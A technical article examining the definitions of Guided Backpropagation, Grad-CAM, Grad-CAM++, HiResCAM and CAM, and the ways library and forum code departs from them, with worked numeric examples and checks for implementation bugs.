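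Captum removes its hooks in a `finally` clause, which runs even if the computation fails halfway. Facebook's TorchRay applies the changed rule only inside a Python context, which restores the earlier state when its block of code ends. In any library, computing the plain gradient before and after the guided map exposes a leak if the two gradients differ. A leak also makes results depend on the order in which a notebook runs its methods, which could explain why two supposedly different methods agree surprisingly well.

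### Why finite differences cannot check the map

The standard test for gradient code is to change each input slightly and measure the change in the output. In the three-unit network, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01 raises the output from 1 to 1.03, a ratio of 3. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 2.01 lowers the output from 1 to 0.99, a ratio of −1. These ratios confirm the plain gradient $(3, -1)$. The same test would reject a correct Guided Backpropagation program, which has to return $(4, 0)$, and accept one whose hooks never ran, because that program returns the plain gradient.

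A smaller step size won't help, because the method doesn't compute the output's rate of change. With a single hidden layer, finite differences can still check the guided map if they are applied to the function left after deleting the negative output weights, because the guided map is that function's gradient. Here the function is $4h_1 + 3h_3$, and finite differences on it give $(4, 0)$. In deeper networks, the blocked signals change from image to image, and in general no function has the guided map as its gradient.

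However, Guided Backpropagation must equal the plain gradient if every upstream signal that arrives at an active ReLU is non-negative. At the ReLU layer nearest the output, both methods receive the same signals. Both pass down zero at inactive units. At active units, the plain gradient passes the signal unchanged, and so does Guided Backpropagation, because it removes only negative signals. Both methods therefore send the same signals to the next ReLU layer, and the same argument applies at each layer down to the input.

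Any network made of ReLUs, linear or convolutional layers and pooling meets this condition if every weight above the lowest ReLU layer is replaced by its absolute value and the output being explained is a logit. Every upstream signal that reaches a ReLU is then a sum of products of non-negative numbers. The lowest layer of weights can keep its signs because no ReLU lies beneath it, and the biases can stay as they are. In the example, this changes the output to $4h_1 + h_2 + 3h_3$. At $x = (1, 2)$ the upstream signals are $(4, 1, 3)$, and the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both give $4(1,0) + 1(1,1) = (5, 1)$, while DeconvNet gives $(8, -2)$.

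Finite differences can now verify the plain gradient, and therefore the guided map, because the two are equal on this network. This check catches code that omits the forward mask, or that applies the clamp at the input layer when the network's map has negative values. It can't catch a missing backward gate, since a program that returns the plain gradient passes. That program fails on the original network, where a backward signal of −1 reaches an active unit. A check of Guided Backpropagation therefore needs both networks, and ideally a version with two hidden layers to detect when the hooks miss a single ReLU.

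### Activations other than ReLU

Springenberg and colleagues state their rule only for the ReLU. The largest network they trained uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero, and they give no guided rule for it. More networks now fall outside the rule. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the design norm in modern architectures. Of the image models in its evaluation, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use the GELU activation, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, MobileNetV4 mixes ReLUs with smooth parts, and ResNet101 is piecewise linear.

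Libraries don't usually raise an error for such a model. In the forum post *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a user ran Captum's Guided Grad-CAM on photographs of skin cancer and got a picture with little information. The user noticed that EfficientNet has no `nn.ReLU` but uses Swish, another name for SiLU, and asked whether this could be the cause. Because Captum found no module to hook, the guided half of the computation was a plain gradient, but we can't tell whether a guided version would have looked better. The same happens with `nn.ReLU6`, a ReLU capped at 6 that MobileNetV2 uses, because PyTorch doesn't define it as a subclass of `nn.ReLU`.

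Attaching the clamp to the other activations makes the code run, but it requires a rule that the paper doesn't define. Suppose the three-unit network uses leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, so the third unit's derivative is 0.1 instead of 0. If "guided" means that signals pass only where the input was positive, the map is still $(4, 0)$. If it means clamping `grad_in`, the third unit contributes $0.1 \cdot 3 = 0.3$, and the map is $4(1,0) + 0.3(1,-1) = (4.3, -0.3)$. Both rules reduce to the published one for an ordinary ReLU, so the published definition doesn't determine which is right.

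With smooth activations such as SiLU, it also matters whether the code clamps `grad_in` or `grad_out`. The two are equivalent when the activation's slope $m$ is non-negative, as it is for the leaky ReLU, because then $\max(0, m\,g) = m\,\max(0, g)$ for any upstream signal $g$. But SiLU, defined as $x$ times the logistic function of $x$, falls slightly before it rises, and its slope at an input of −2 is about −0.09. If the upstream signal there is −1, clamping after multiplying by the slope (`grad_in`) passes 0.09, while clamping before (`grad_out`) passes 0. If the signal is +1, clamping after passes 0, while clamping before passes −0.09, a negative signal that guided backpropagation is meant to remove.

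A programmer who needs such a map should choose a rule, document it and name it as a declared variant. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) does this for a different method, semantic pullbacks. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, it leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies the upstream signal by a "softened gate" instead of the usual derivative. A reader can check code against that rule for any of the three activations, but can't check a "Guided Backpropagation" map of a vision transformer without knowing which rule the programmer chose.

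## Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM: the definitions and how code departs from them

Grad-CAM turns the feature maps of one convolutional layer into a coarse heat map for one class. It weights each feature map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Grad-CAM* because pixel-level methods such as Guided Backpropagation produce sharp maps that hardly depend on the class. For the paper's photograph of a cat and a dog, the Guided Backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look nearly the same.

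### The equations

The backward pass starts from $y^c$, the logit of class $c$, and stops at the chosen layer. Call that layer's feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ and let each have $Z$ cells. The weight of feature map $k$ is its gradient averaged over all cells, and the heat map is the ReLU of the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

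Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 map for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, and bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the image's size. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they expect cells with a negative sum to belong to other classes.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map:

$$L^c_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = L^c_{\text{Guided Backprop}} \odot \mathrm{upsample}\big(L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}\big)$$

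Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, is meant to be as sharp as the first and as specific to the class as the second. In one study, 43 crowd workers were asked which of two objects a map depicted, and they answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone. A mistake in either factor carries over into the product.

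The definition of $A^k$ as the feature maps "of a convolutional layer" leaves open whether to take them before or after the ReLU, which matters in code. The paper's overview diagram specifies rectified feature maps, the output of the ReLU after the convolution. The appendix also mixes up the two equations, reporting the effect of removing the ReLU from the first, which contains no ReLU. A programmer who trusted that wording might apply a ReLU to the gradients, as some published code does.

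### A two-by-two example

Let the layer have two feature maps with four cells each, and let $G^k$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to $A^k$:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}-4&4\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are $\alpha_1 = (-4+4+4+0)/4 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = -2/4 = -\tfrac12$, so

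$$A^1 - \tfrac12 A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A real network can produce these numbers. Its input is a two-channel "image" equal to $A^1$ and $A^2$. A 1 × 1 convolution copies both channels, a ReLU follows, and one linear layer without a bias computes the logit, with the entries of $G^1$ and $G^2$ as its eight weights.

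| Rule | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation, cell by cell, then ReLU | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the positive gradients only | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No last ReLU, rescaled to 0–1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Gradients with the sign reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Selvaraju and colleagues negate the gradient on purpose to produce a "counterfactual explanation", which shows the regions that count against the class. A program produces the same map by accident when it differentiates a loss that falls as the logit rises.

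### HiResCAM and the case against averaging

The cell-by-cell product is a published method too. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, define it as

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

and apply a ReLU for display. Code that skips the averaging step and calls the result Grad-CAM has therefore implemented HiResCAM under the wrong name. The shapes fit either way, so the program runs.

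The example illustrates their objection to averaging. The linear layer adds up the products of weight and activation, which are −12 in the top left cell, 4 in the bottom left and −4 in the bottom right, giving a logit of −12. The top left cell lowered the logit most, but Grad-CAM scores it highest because averaging replaced its gradient of −4 with a weight of 1. HiResCAM highlights only the bottom left cell, the one that raised the logit.

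Draelos and Carin prove this in general for networks in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, because the products are then the terms that the layer sums. The proof separates the two methods only in networks that flatten their feature maps straight into one linear layer, like the 2 × 2 example. It doesn't apply to VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. ResNets and DenseNets have only one, but they average each feature map first, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. HiResCAM may well be more faithful in other networks too, but showing that requires other evidence.

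A correct Grad-CAM program has to return the 2 in the top left cell, even if that value is misleading, so averaging is not a bug.

### Positive gradients and Grad-CAM++

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, report finding implementations that set negative gradients to zero before averaging but still use the name Grad-CAM. Lerma and Lucas call this version Grad-CAM⁺. In the example, the weights become 2 and 0, so the second feature map, which counts against the class, no longer contributes. The Keras visualisation library tf-keras-vis also uses positive gradients in its version of LayerCAM, a separate published method, but it documents this and exposes the rule as a parameter.

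Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, start from the observation that an average favours large objects. If three feature maps of 80 cells respond in 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a gradient of 1 in each of these, their Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller objects fade from the map. They give every cell its own coefficient $a_{ij}^k$ instead:

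$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big), \qquad a_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}^k\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k}$$

Here $g_{ij}^k$ is the gradient of the logit $S$, and $Y = \exp(S)$. The coefficient is 0 where the gradient is 0. (This is the simplified form that Lerma and Lucas give, equivalent to the one in most code.)

The derivation requires $Y$ to equal $\sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$ and differentiates this equation twice to isolate the coefficients. Lerma and Lucas show that this doesn't work. There is only one equation per class and a huge number of unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions. The derivation also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $ax = x^2$ for $a$ by differentiating both sides, which gives $a = 2x$. The choice of exponential is also arbitrary,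 since $\exp(\lambda S)$ with any positive $\lambda$ would work equally well but give different coefficients. In the 2 × 2 example, the weights are $\tfrac49 Y$ and 0, so the sum is $\tfrac{16}{9}Y$ instead of the required $Y$.

The formula seems to be the only workable standard for checking Grad-CAM++ code, because it is explicit and is what people run. Every program that implements the formula correctly would fail a test of whether the weights reproduce the class score.

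The formula is also numerically unstable when $g_{ij}^k \sum A^k$ is close to −2, because the denominator is then close to zero. Over 10,000 photographs, Lerma and Lucas found coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101.4 and 559,240.56. The first equals $-2^{22}/3$ to within the precision of 32-bit numbers, so the denominator was three rounding steps from zero.

Such a coefficient can reach the map only if the activations are taken before the ReLU, where their sum can be negative. With a sum of −4 and a gradient of 0.499, the coefficient is 250, and this one cell can dominate the weight of its feature map. After the ReLU, the sum can't be negative, so a denominator near zero requires a negative gradient, and the formula then multiplies the coefficient by zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids the worst cases, but this departure from the definition should be documented.

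For a sample photograph in VGG-16, most of the coefficients lay roughly between 0.48 and 0.53. If they were all exactly ½, Grad-CAM++ would equal Grad-CAM⁺ up to a constant factor, which is the "equivalence" in the title of Lerma and Lucas's paper. They suggest that Grad-CAM++ often scores better than Grad-CAM because of the positive gradients, not the coefficients. An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues supports this, because Grad-CAM++ did much worse when negative gradients were included. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still credits the "higher-order derivative terms" with the better localisation.

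### The last ReLU

Captum's `LayerGradCam` class leaves out the final ReLU unless the user sets `relu_attributions=True`. The documentation states this and explains that the sign may be useful. Captum's Guided Grad-CAM class does use the non-negative map, according to the library's *Guided GradCAM* page. For the bottom right cell of the example, `LayerGradCam` therefore gives −1 by default, while the Guided Grad-CAM class uses 0. MindSpore, a deep-learning framework from Huawei, applies the ReLU in its Grad-CAM code.

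Captum's default is a declared variant, but it becomes an error if the user plots the result with the usual rescaling to 0–1. In the example, rescaling turns the −1 into 0 and every 0 into 1/3, so the top right cell gets a positive score although neither feature map is active there.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured how much the ReLU helps locate objects. They drew a box around the largest region above 15% of the map's maximum and counted how often the box or the predicted class was wrong. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. They attribute the difference to negative values that belong to other classes. If they also rescaled the signed maps to 0–1, zeros would have become positive, which probably contributed to the error. In the 2 × 2 example, three cells instead of two would then pass the 15% threshold.

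Good results don't show that code follows the definition. In the same experiment, two departures from the definition localised objects slightly better than Grad-CAM did. Taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error to 58.19%, and using the guided rule at the ReLUs lowered it to 59.14%.

### The CAM identity

For one family of networks, the right answer is available without any backward pass. CAM, or class activation mapping, is the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. It needs a network whose last feature maps go through global average pooling, which reduces each map to its mean $F^k$, and then through one linear layer:

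$$F^k = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k, \qquad y^c = \sum_k w_k^c F^k + b^c, \qquad L^c_{\text{CAM}} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k$$

Raising one cell of $A^k$ by a small amount raises $F^k$ by $1/Z$ of that amount. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and averaging doesn't change it:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \;\Rightarrow\; L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \frac1Z\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(L^c_{\text{CAM}}\big)$$

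Selvaraju and colleagues say in their main text that $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c$, and mention the missing factor of $1/Z$ only in their appendix. With 7 × 7 feature maps, as in the usual ResNets, a test that required equality would reject correct code because its $\alpha_k^c$ would be 49 times smaller than $w_k^c$.

As an example of the test, suppose $A^1$ and $A^2$ stay the same but the last layer is replaced by average pooling and the weights 4 and −2. CAM gives 8, 0, 4 and −4 in the four cells (top row first). Applying the ReLU and dividing by 4 gives 2, 0, 1, 0, which is the Grad-CAM map from before. Code that keeps only positive gradients returns 3, 0, 1, 0 and fails, because this is not a constant multiple of the Grad-CAM map. The same code would pass if both weights were positive, so the class under test should have some negative weights.

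The identity doesn't distinguish Grad-CAM from HiResCAM, since both give the same map in these networks, but the example with the fully connected layer does. Running both small networks catches the missing average, the positive gradients and, if the comparison includes the sign, the missing ReLU.

### Which layer

The definition allows any convolutional layer but recommends the last one. Using an earlier layer is therefore not an error, but it changes the result a lot. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse at layers closer to the input. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) found the same with brain scans, where maps from the two earliest layer groups were diffuse and scored lower than later ones on all but one task. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers state which layer they used.

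A default setting can apply Grad-CAM at a poor layer without the user noticing. If the user names no layer, MindSpore's Grad-CAM uses the input. The "feature maps" are then the three colour channels, and the output is their weighted sum, with negative values set to zero. This is a greyscale copy of the photograph, so it would show plenty of recognisable detail.

A less obvious choice is between the convolution and the ReLU that follows it. Suppose the zeros in $A^1$ and $A^2$ were −1 before the ReLU. The backward pass blocks the gradient in those cells, so the average of $G^1$ falls from 1 to 0, while that of $G^2$ stays at −½. The map becomes

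$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(-\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\right) = \begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which highlights the two cells where the second feature is absent. Real networks seem less sensitive. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried the convolution, the ReLU and the normalisation layer after it, in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Grad-CAM did "a bit worse" with the convolution. But users run into this choice all the time, because Captum's documentation example passes a convolution module, `net.conv4`. In a network with a ReLU after that module, passing the ReLU instead gives the rectified maps that Selvaraju and colleagues used.

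The term "last convolutional layer" is ambiguous for DenseNets. Each layer of a DenseNet-121 adds 32 feature maps to a growing stack, which has 1,024 maps at the end. In the forum thread *Densenet121 and GuidedGradCam*, a user unsure which layer to choose passed the very last convolution to Captum, and so explained the prediction with only 32 of the 1,024 maps. *CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) calls `conv5_block16_concat` the final convolutional layer, although it is the operation that joins the last 32 maps to the rest. This is a better choice because it includes the whole stack, and readers can reproduce it because the paper names the layer.

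### Vision transformers

Vision transformers lack the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM uses. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Many add a class token, from which the last layer computes the prediction. To apply Grad-CAM, a programmer has to choose which tokens supply the weights and where in the network to read them, then arrange the patch scores in a grid.

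*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM to these models. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited an earlier one they followed, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. For one standard model, ViT-B/16, Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions and show that these can highlight the object, its surroundings or almost nothing. Code that applies Grad-CAM to such a model can therefore be checked against a paper's definition only if the paper states the layer, the tokens and the weighting.

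Some of the blank maps are correct results. Only the class token from the last block's output goes to the classifier, so the patch tokens in that output don't affect the prediction. Their gradients are zero, and so are the weights averaged from those gradients. Computing the map from an earlier block's output avoids this.

An implementation can be wrong in how it arranges tokens in a grid. ViT-B/16 turns a 224 × 224 image into one class token followed by 196 patch tokens. Code should drop the first token and arrange the rest in 14 rows of 14. If it drops the last token instead, 196 remain and the program still runs, but every score moves one patch to the right, and the score for the last patch in each row moves to the start of the next row.

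### Hooks that capture the wrong tensor

Grad-CAM code usually needs two hooks, one that stores the layer's activations in the forward pass and one that stores the gradient in the backward pass. In the forum thread *GradCam implementation error with vgg16*, a user stored the activations correctly but took the gradient of the input image. An image has three channels, so averaging the gradient over each channel gave only three weights. The program multiplied the first three of the layer's 512 feature maps by these weights and left the other 509 unchanged. The heat map was therefore almost exactly the layer's average activation and barely depended on the prediction. PyTorch raised no error, and the user noticed only that the picture made no sense.

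Comparing the number of weights with the number of feature maps would have exposed this mistake, but it wouldn't catch a related one, in which a backward hook on the convolution stores `grad_in` where Grad-CAM needs `grad_out`. The last convolution of VGG-16 has 512 input and 512 output feature maps, all 14 × 14, so either gradient has the right shape. Testing the same hook code against the CAM identity on a small network with average pooling can help catch this error.

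The user's program also averages the gradients over both the batch and the spatial dimensions, then applies the weights to the first image only. With eight images in the batch, the other seven would influence the first one's heat map. This weakness doesn't show up with a single image.

The user also asked whether it was right to leave out the ReLU after the last convolution. The answer depends on whether the model's ReLUs work in place. They originally did, and the forward hook on the convolution stored a reference to its output, which the ReLU then overwrote with rectified values. The user's second attempt hit a known conflict between in-place ReLUs and backward hooks. Turning off the in-place setting, as a reply suggested, removed the error, but a hook on the convolution then stored unrectified values. Hooking the ReLU itself gives the same activations under both settings.

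### Maps that are zero everywhere

In the forum thread *GradCam*, a user reported that Captum's Guided Grad-CAM map for the class "4" was blank, although the network had recognised the handwritten 4 with a probability of 0.999. The user's own Grad-CAM program also returned a blank map. When the user removed the last ReLU, they found values as low as −50. A reply suggested that the gradients might be mostly negative and recommended looking at the gradients and activations separately.

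Two independent programs gave the same result, which suggests that the code was right. The definition gives an all-zero map whenever the weighted sum is negative or zero in every cell, and this can happen even if the network found strong evidence for the class. For example, a single 2×2 feature map might have an activation of 3 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, with gradients of 2, −4, −4 and 0. The top left cell adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the logit of a linear last layer. But the average gradient is −1.5, so the weighted value is −4.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The user's network flattens its feature maps into fully connected layers, so its gradients can differ between cells in this way.

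The user wondered whether to take absolute values instead. That would fill the blank map, but it would highlight the cells with the most negative weighted sums.

A blank map is more suspicious in a network with average pooling, where the logit equals the mean of the CAM map plus the bias $b^c$. If the CAM map has no positive cell, the logit can't exceed the bias. A blank Grad-CAM map for a class whose logit is above its bias is therefore proof of a bug. In any network, computing the map from the probability instead of the logit can also cause a blank map. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found nearly black maps when the output was close to 1.

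Code can also hide blank maps. If it divides a blank map by its maximum, it computes 0/0. If it omits the last ReLU and rescales from the minimum to the maximum, it produces a normal-looking picture in which the brightest cell is the least negative one. CLEVR-XAI reports dropping the affected images from its analysis. This is reasonable when the score would be undefined, but it removes cases in which Grad-CAM had nothing to show, so the remaining average probably overstates how well the method performs.

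### Enlarging the map

Captum's Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the map with nearest-neighbour copying by default, where Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation. The documentation mentions the difference and explains that nearest-neighbour copying also works for one- and three-dimensional data. For images, setting `interpolate_mode="bilinear"` restores the published version.

Bilinear upsampling can align the map with the image in two ways, and the `align_corners` setting in PyTorch's interpolation function determines which is used. The centre of the first cell in a 14 × 14 map belongs about 8 pixels from the edge of a 224-pixel image, but turning `align_corners` on moves it to the edge itself. This shift is hard to see because it shrinks to zero toward the middle of the image. It matters more for a 7 × 7 map, where it reaches about 16 pixels.

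Cropping causes larger shifts. A common preparation scales a photograph's shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 × 224. A 4:3 landscape photograph becomes 341 pixels wide, and the crop begins 58 pixels from its left edge. If the program stretches the heat map over the whole photograph, highlighted regions near that edge move by about a sixth of the photograph's width. The VGG-16 program in the forum thread resizes the map to the original file's dimensions, which is correct only if the preparation cropped nothing.

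Padding can put a correctly enlarged map slightly out of place. The digit network from the thread about blank maps adds a border of zeros before each of its four convolutions and produces a final 9 × 9 map for a 28 × 28 image. Tracing back through the layers shows that the leftmost column of cells responds to an area centred three pixels outside the image, but interpolation draws that column one pixel inside. The code is correct, because the definition assumes that the feature maps and the image line up.

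### Errors in the product

Guided Grad-CAM adds a few problems that neither factor has alone, including one with signs. Suppose the Guided Backpropagation map for the 2 × 2 example, at the same resolution, is 1, 2, −1 and −3. Multiplying it by the Grad-CAM map 2, 0, 1, 0 gives 2, 0, −1, 0. A user who builds the product by hand from Captum's `LayerGradCam`, which keeps negative values by default, multiplies by 2, 0, 1, −1 instead and gets 2, 0, −1, 3. The last cell should be 0, but it has the highest score in the map because both of its factors are negative.

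The order of the computations also matters. If the hooks for Guided Backpropagation are still active when the program computes the Grad-CAM weights, those weights come from guided gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this variant and found that it had a slightly lower localisation error than Grad-CAM but was less specific to the class. The buggy code would therefore score better on a benchmark that measures only localisation. If the guided hooks instead miss functional ReLUs, the program multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the plain gradient.

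If Captum can't enlarge the Grad-CAM map to match the input, it issues a warning and returns an empty result for that input. It doesn't detect a layer whose grid fails to correspond to the image, as when transformer tokens are rearranged incorrectly, because the sizes still match after interpolation. The sharp edges from Guided Backpropagation then make the Guided Grad-CAM product look precise even where the coarse Grad-CAM map highlights the wrong place.

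## Explaining the class score or the class probability

Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM's backward pass as starting from the class score "before the softmax". Many programs start from the probability instead, often only because of how the model was built. The ready-made classifiers in Keras end in a softmax layer by default, while those in torchvision end with the logits. Taking the output for class $c$ therefore gives a probability in Keras and a logit in torchvision. Both have gradients, so neither program stops with an error. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reports Grad-CAM programs that use probabilities and cites one written for TensorFlow.

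### The gradient of a probability

Let $y^k$ be the logit of class $k$ and $p^c$ the softmax probability of class $c$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^c} = p^c(1-p^c), \qquad \frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^k} = -\,p^c p^k \quad (k \neq c).$$

A pixel or feature-map cell $x$ can affect $p^c$ through every logit, so the chain rule adds up all the routes:

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial x} = p^c(1-p^c)\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x} - \sum_{k\neq c} p^c p^k \frac{\partial y^k}{\partial x} = p^c\sum_{k\neq c} p^k\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial y^k}{\partial x}\right)$$

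The second step holds because $1-p^c$ is the sum of the other classes' probabilities. Grad-CAM++ (Chattopadhyay et al.) had already given an equivalent formula for feature maps.

If increasing $x$ raises every logit by the same amount, the differences between the logits' gradients are zero. The gradient of the probability is then also zero, even though the gradient of the class logit can be large.

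The choice matters much less for a binary classifier with a single sigmoid output, because the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. The two maps therefore differ only by a positive factor.

### From gradients to heat maps

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, extends this relation from gradients to Grad-CAM maps. Let $E^k_{\text{logit}}$ be the map for class $k$ before the final ReLU, computed from the logit, and $E^c_{\text{prob}}$ the one computed from the probability. Then

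$$E^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c\sum_{k\neq c} p^k\left(E^c_{\text{logit}} - E^k_{\text{logit}}\right).$$

The proof is short. Up to the final ReLU, Grad-CAM is linear in the gradients, so the formula for gradients carries over to maps. The ReLU is not linear, which is why the theorem applies only before it. It also holds for HiResCAM, but not for methods that clamp the gradients, such as Grad-CAM++. (One intermediate line of Cai's proof has the two gradients in the wrong order. The final formula is right, but code based on that line would reverse the map's sign.)

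Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, had proved the same relation up to a constant factor. They showed that the probability map is proportional to the target class's logit map minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit maps, where each class's weight is its share of the total probability assigned to the non-target classes.

As an example, take two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and logit maps $(2, 3)$ and $(0, 4)$ over two locations. The logit map for the first class peaks at the second location. The probability map is

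$$0.9\cdot 0.1\cdot\big((2,3)-(0,4)\big) = 0.09\cdot(2,-1) = (0.18,\,-0.09),$$

and after the ReLU only the first location remains. The second location supports the first class, but it supports the second class more.

These numbers come from a small network with feature maps $A^1 = (1, 0)$ and $A^2 = (0, 1)$, followed by average pooling and a linear layer with weights $(4, 6)$ for the first class and $(0, 8)$ for the second. The biases are $\ln 9 - 1 \approx 1.197$ and 0, so the logits are 6.197 and 4, which give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

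When there are many classes, the factors $p^k$ mean that only classes with substantial probability contribute much to the probability map. If a network gives "boxer" a probability of 0.9 and "bull mastiff" 0.1, the map shows what distinguishes these two breeds. It shows little of what distinguishes a dog from a teapot, because "teapot" has almost no probability.

### When the prediction is nearly certain

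The weights $p^c p^k$ in the theorem add up to $p^c(1-p^c)$. The sum is 0.25 when $p^c$ is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9, and about 0.000001 when it is 0.999999. It is also small when $p^c$ is close to 0, so a probability map for an unlikely class has tiny values.

Most programs rescale a heat map for display, so a small factor alone doesn't make the map unreadable. But some add a constant such as $10^{-7}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and a map whose largest value is $10^{-15}$ then looks blank.

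Rounding does more damage, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability of $1 - 10^{-15}$ becomes exactly 1. The usual backward step for softmax then computes $p^c(1-p^c) = 0$ for the target but keeps the terms $-p^c p^k$ for the other classes, since $10^{-15}$ itself is representable. The target's map drops out, and the program returns only the other maps with their signs reversed. With the two maps from the example, the result is proportional to $(0, -4)$ instead of $(2, -1)$. After the ReLU, both locations are zero, so rescaling can't recover the first.

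Cai gives an example in this range, in which the ResNet-18 classifier recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the probability. Cai attributes the failure to the vanishing gradient, though rounding may also have contributed.

Cai's remedy is to differentiate the sum $y^c + \ln p^c$, called ReST. Its map is the logit map plus $\sum_{k\neq c} p^k(E^c_{\text{logit}} - E^k_{\text{logit}})$, so it doesn't vanish. In the example it gives $(2.2, 2.9)$, which still peaks at the second location. If the class probabilities were equal, it would give $(3, 2.5)$ and peak at the first. ReST therefore mixes an explanation of the class score with an explanation of the class probability, in proportions that depend on how confident the network is about each image.

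### Changing the logits without changing a prediction

The main argument for explaining probabilities is that different logits can produce the same probabilities. Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^t$, which cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that because $t$ can depend on the image, one can give a classifier almost any logit gradients without changing its predictions or loss. They call individual logit gradients "meaningless on their own".

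In the two-location network, let $t$ be four times the sum of the first feature map. The logit maps become $(6, 3)$ and $(4, 4)$, and the peak for the first class moves to the first location. The difference between the maps is still $(2, -1)$, so the probability map doesn't change.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) tried this on VGG-19. They added up the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The highlighted regions in the logit-based Grad-CAM maps for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top left corner of the image, while the probability-based maps stayed the same. Someone could tamper with a published model in this way without changing the probabilities its users see.

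The bright corner is odd, however. Grad-CAM averages gradients across locations, so a term that depends on one cell gives every feature map the same extra weight. If the feature maps are taken after the ReLU, the map should brighten wherever the total activation is high, according to the published equation. In the two-location network, the same change turns $(2, 3)$ into $(7, 8)$, while HiResCAM, which doesn't average, gives $(12, 3)$. A program that skipped the averaging would produce the bright corner, and one that took the feature maps before the ReLU might too. The vulnerability doesn't depend on this, as the map $(6, 3)$ shows.

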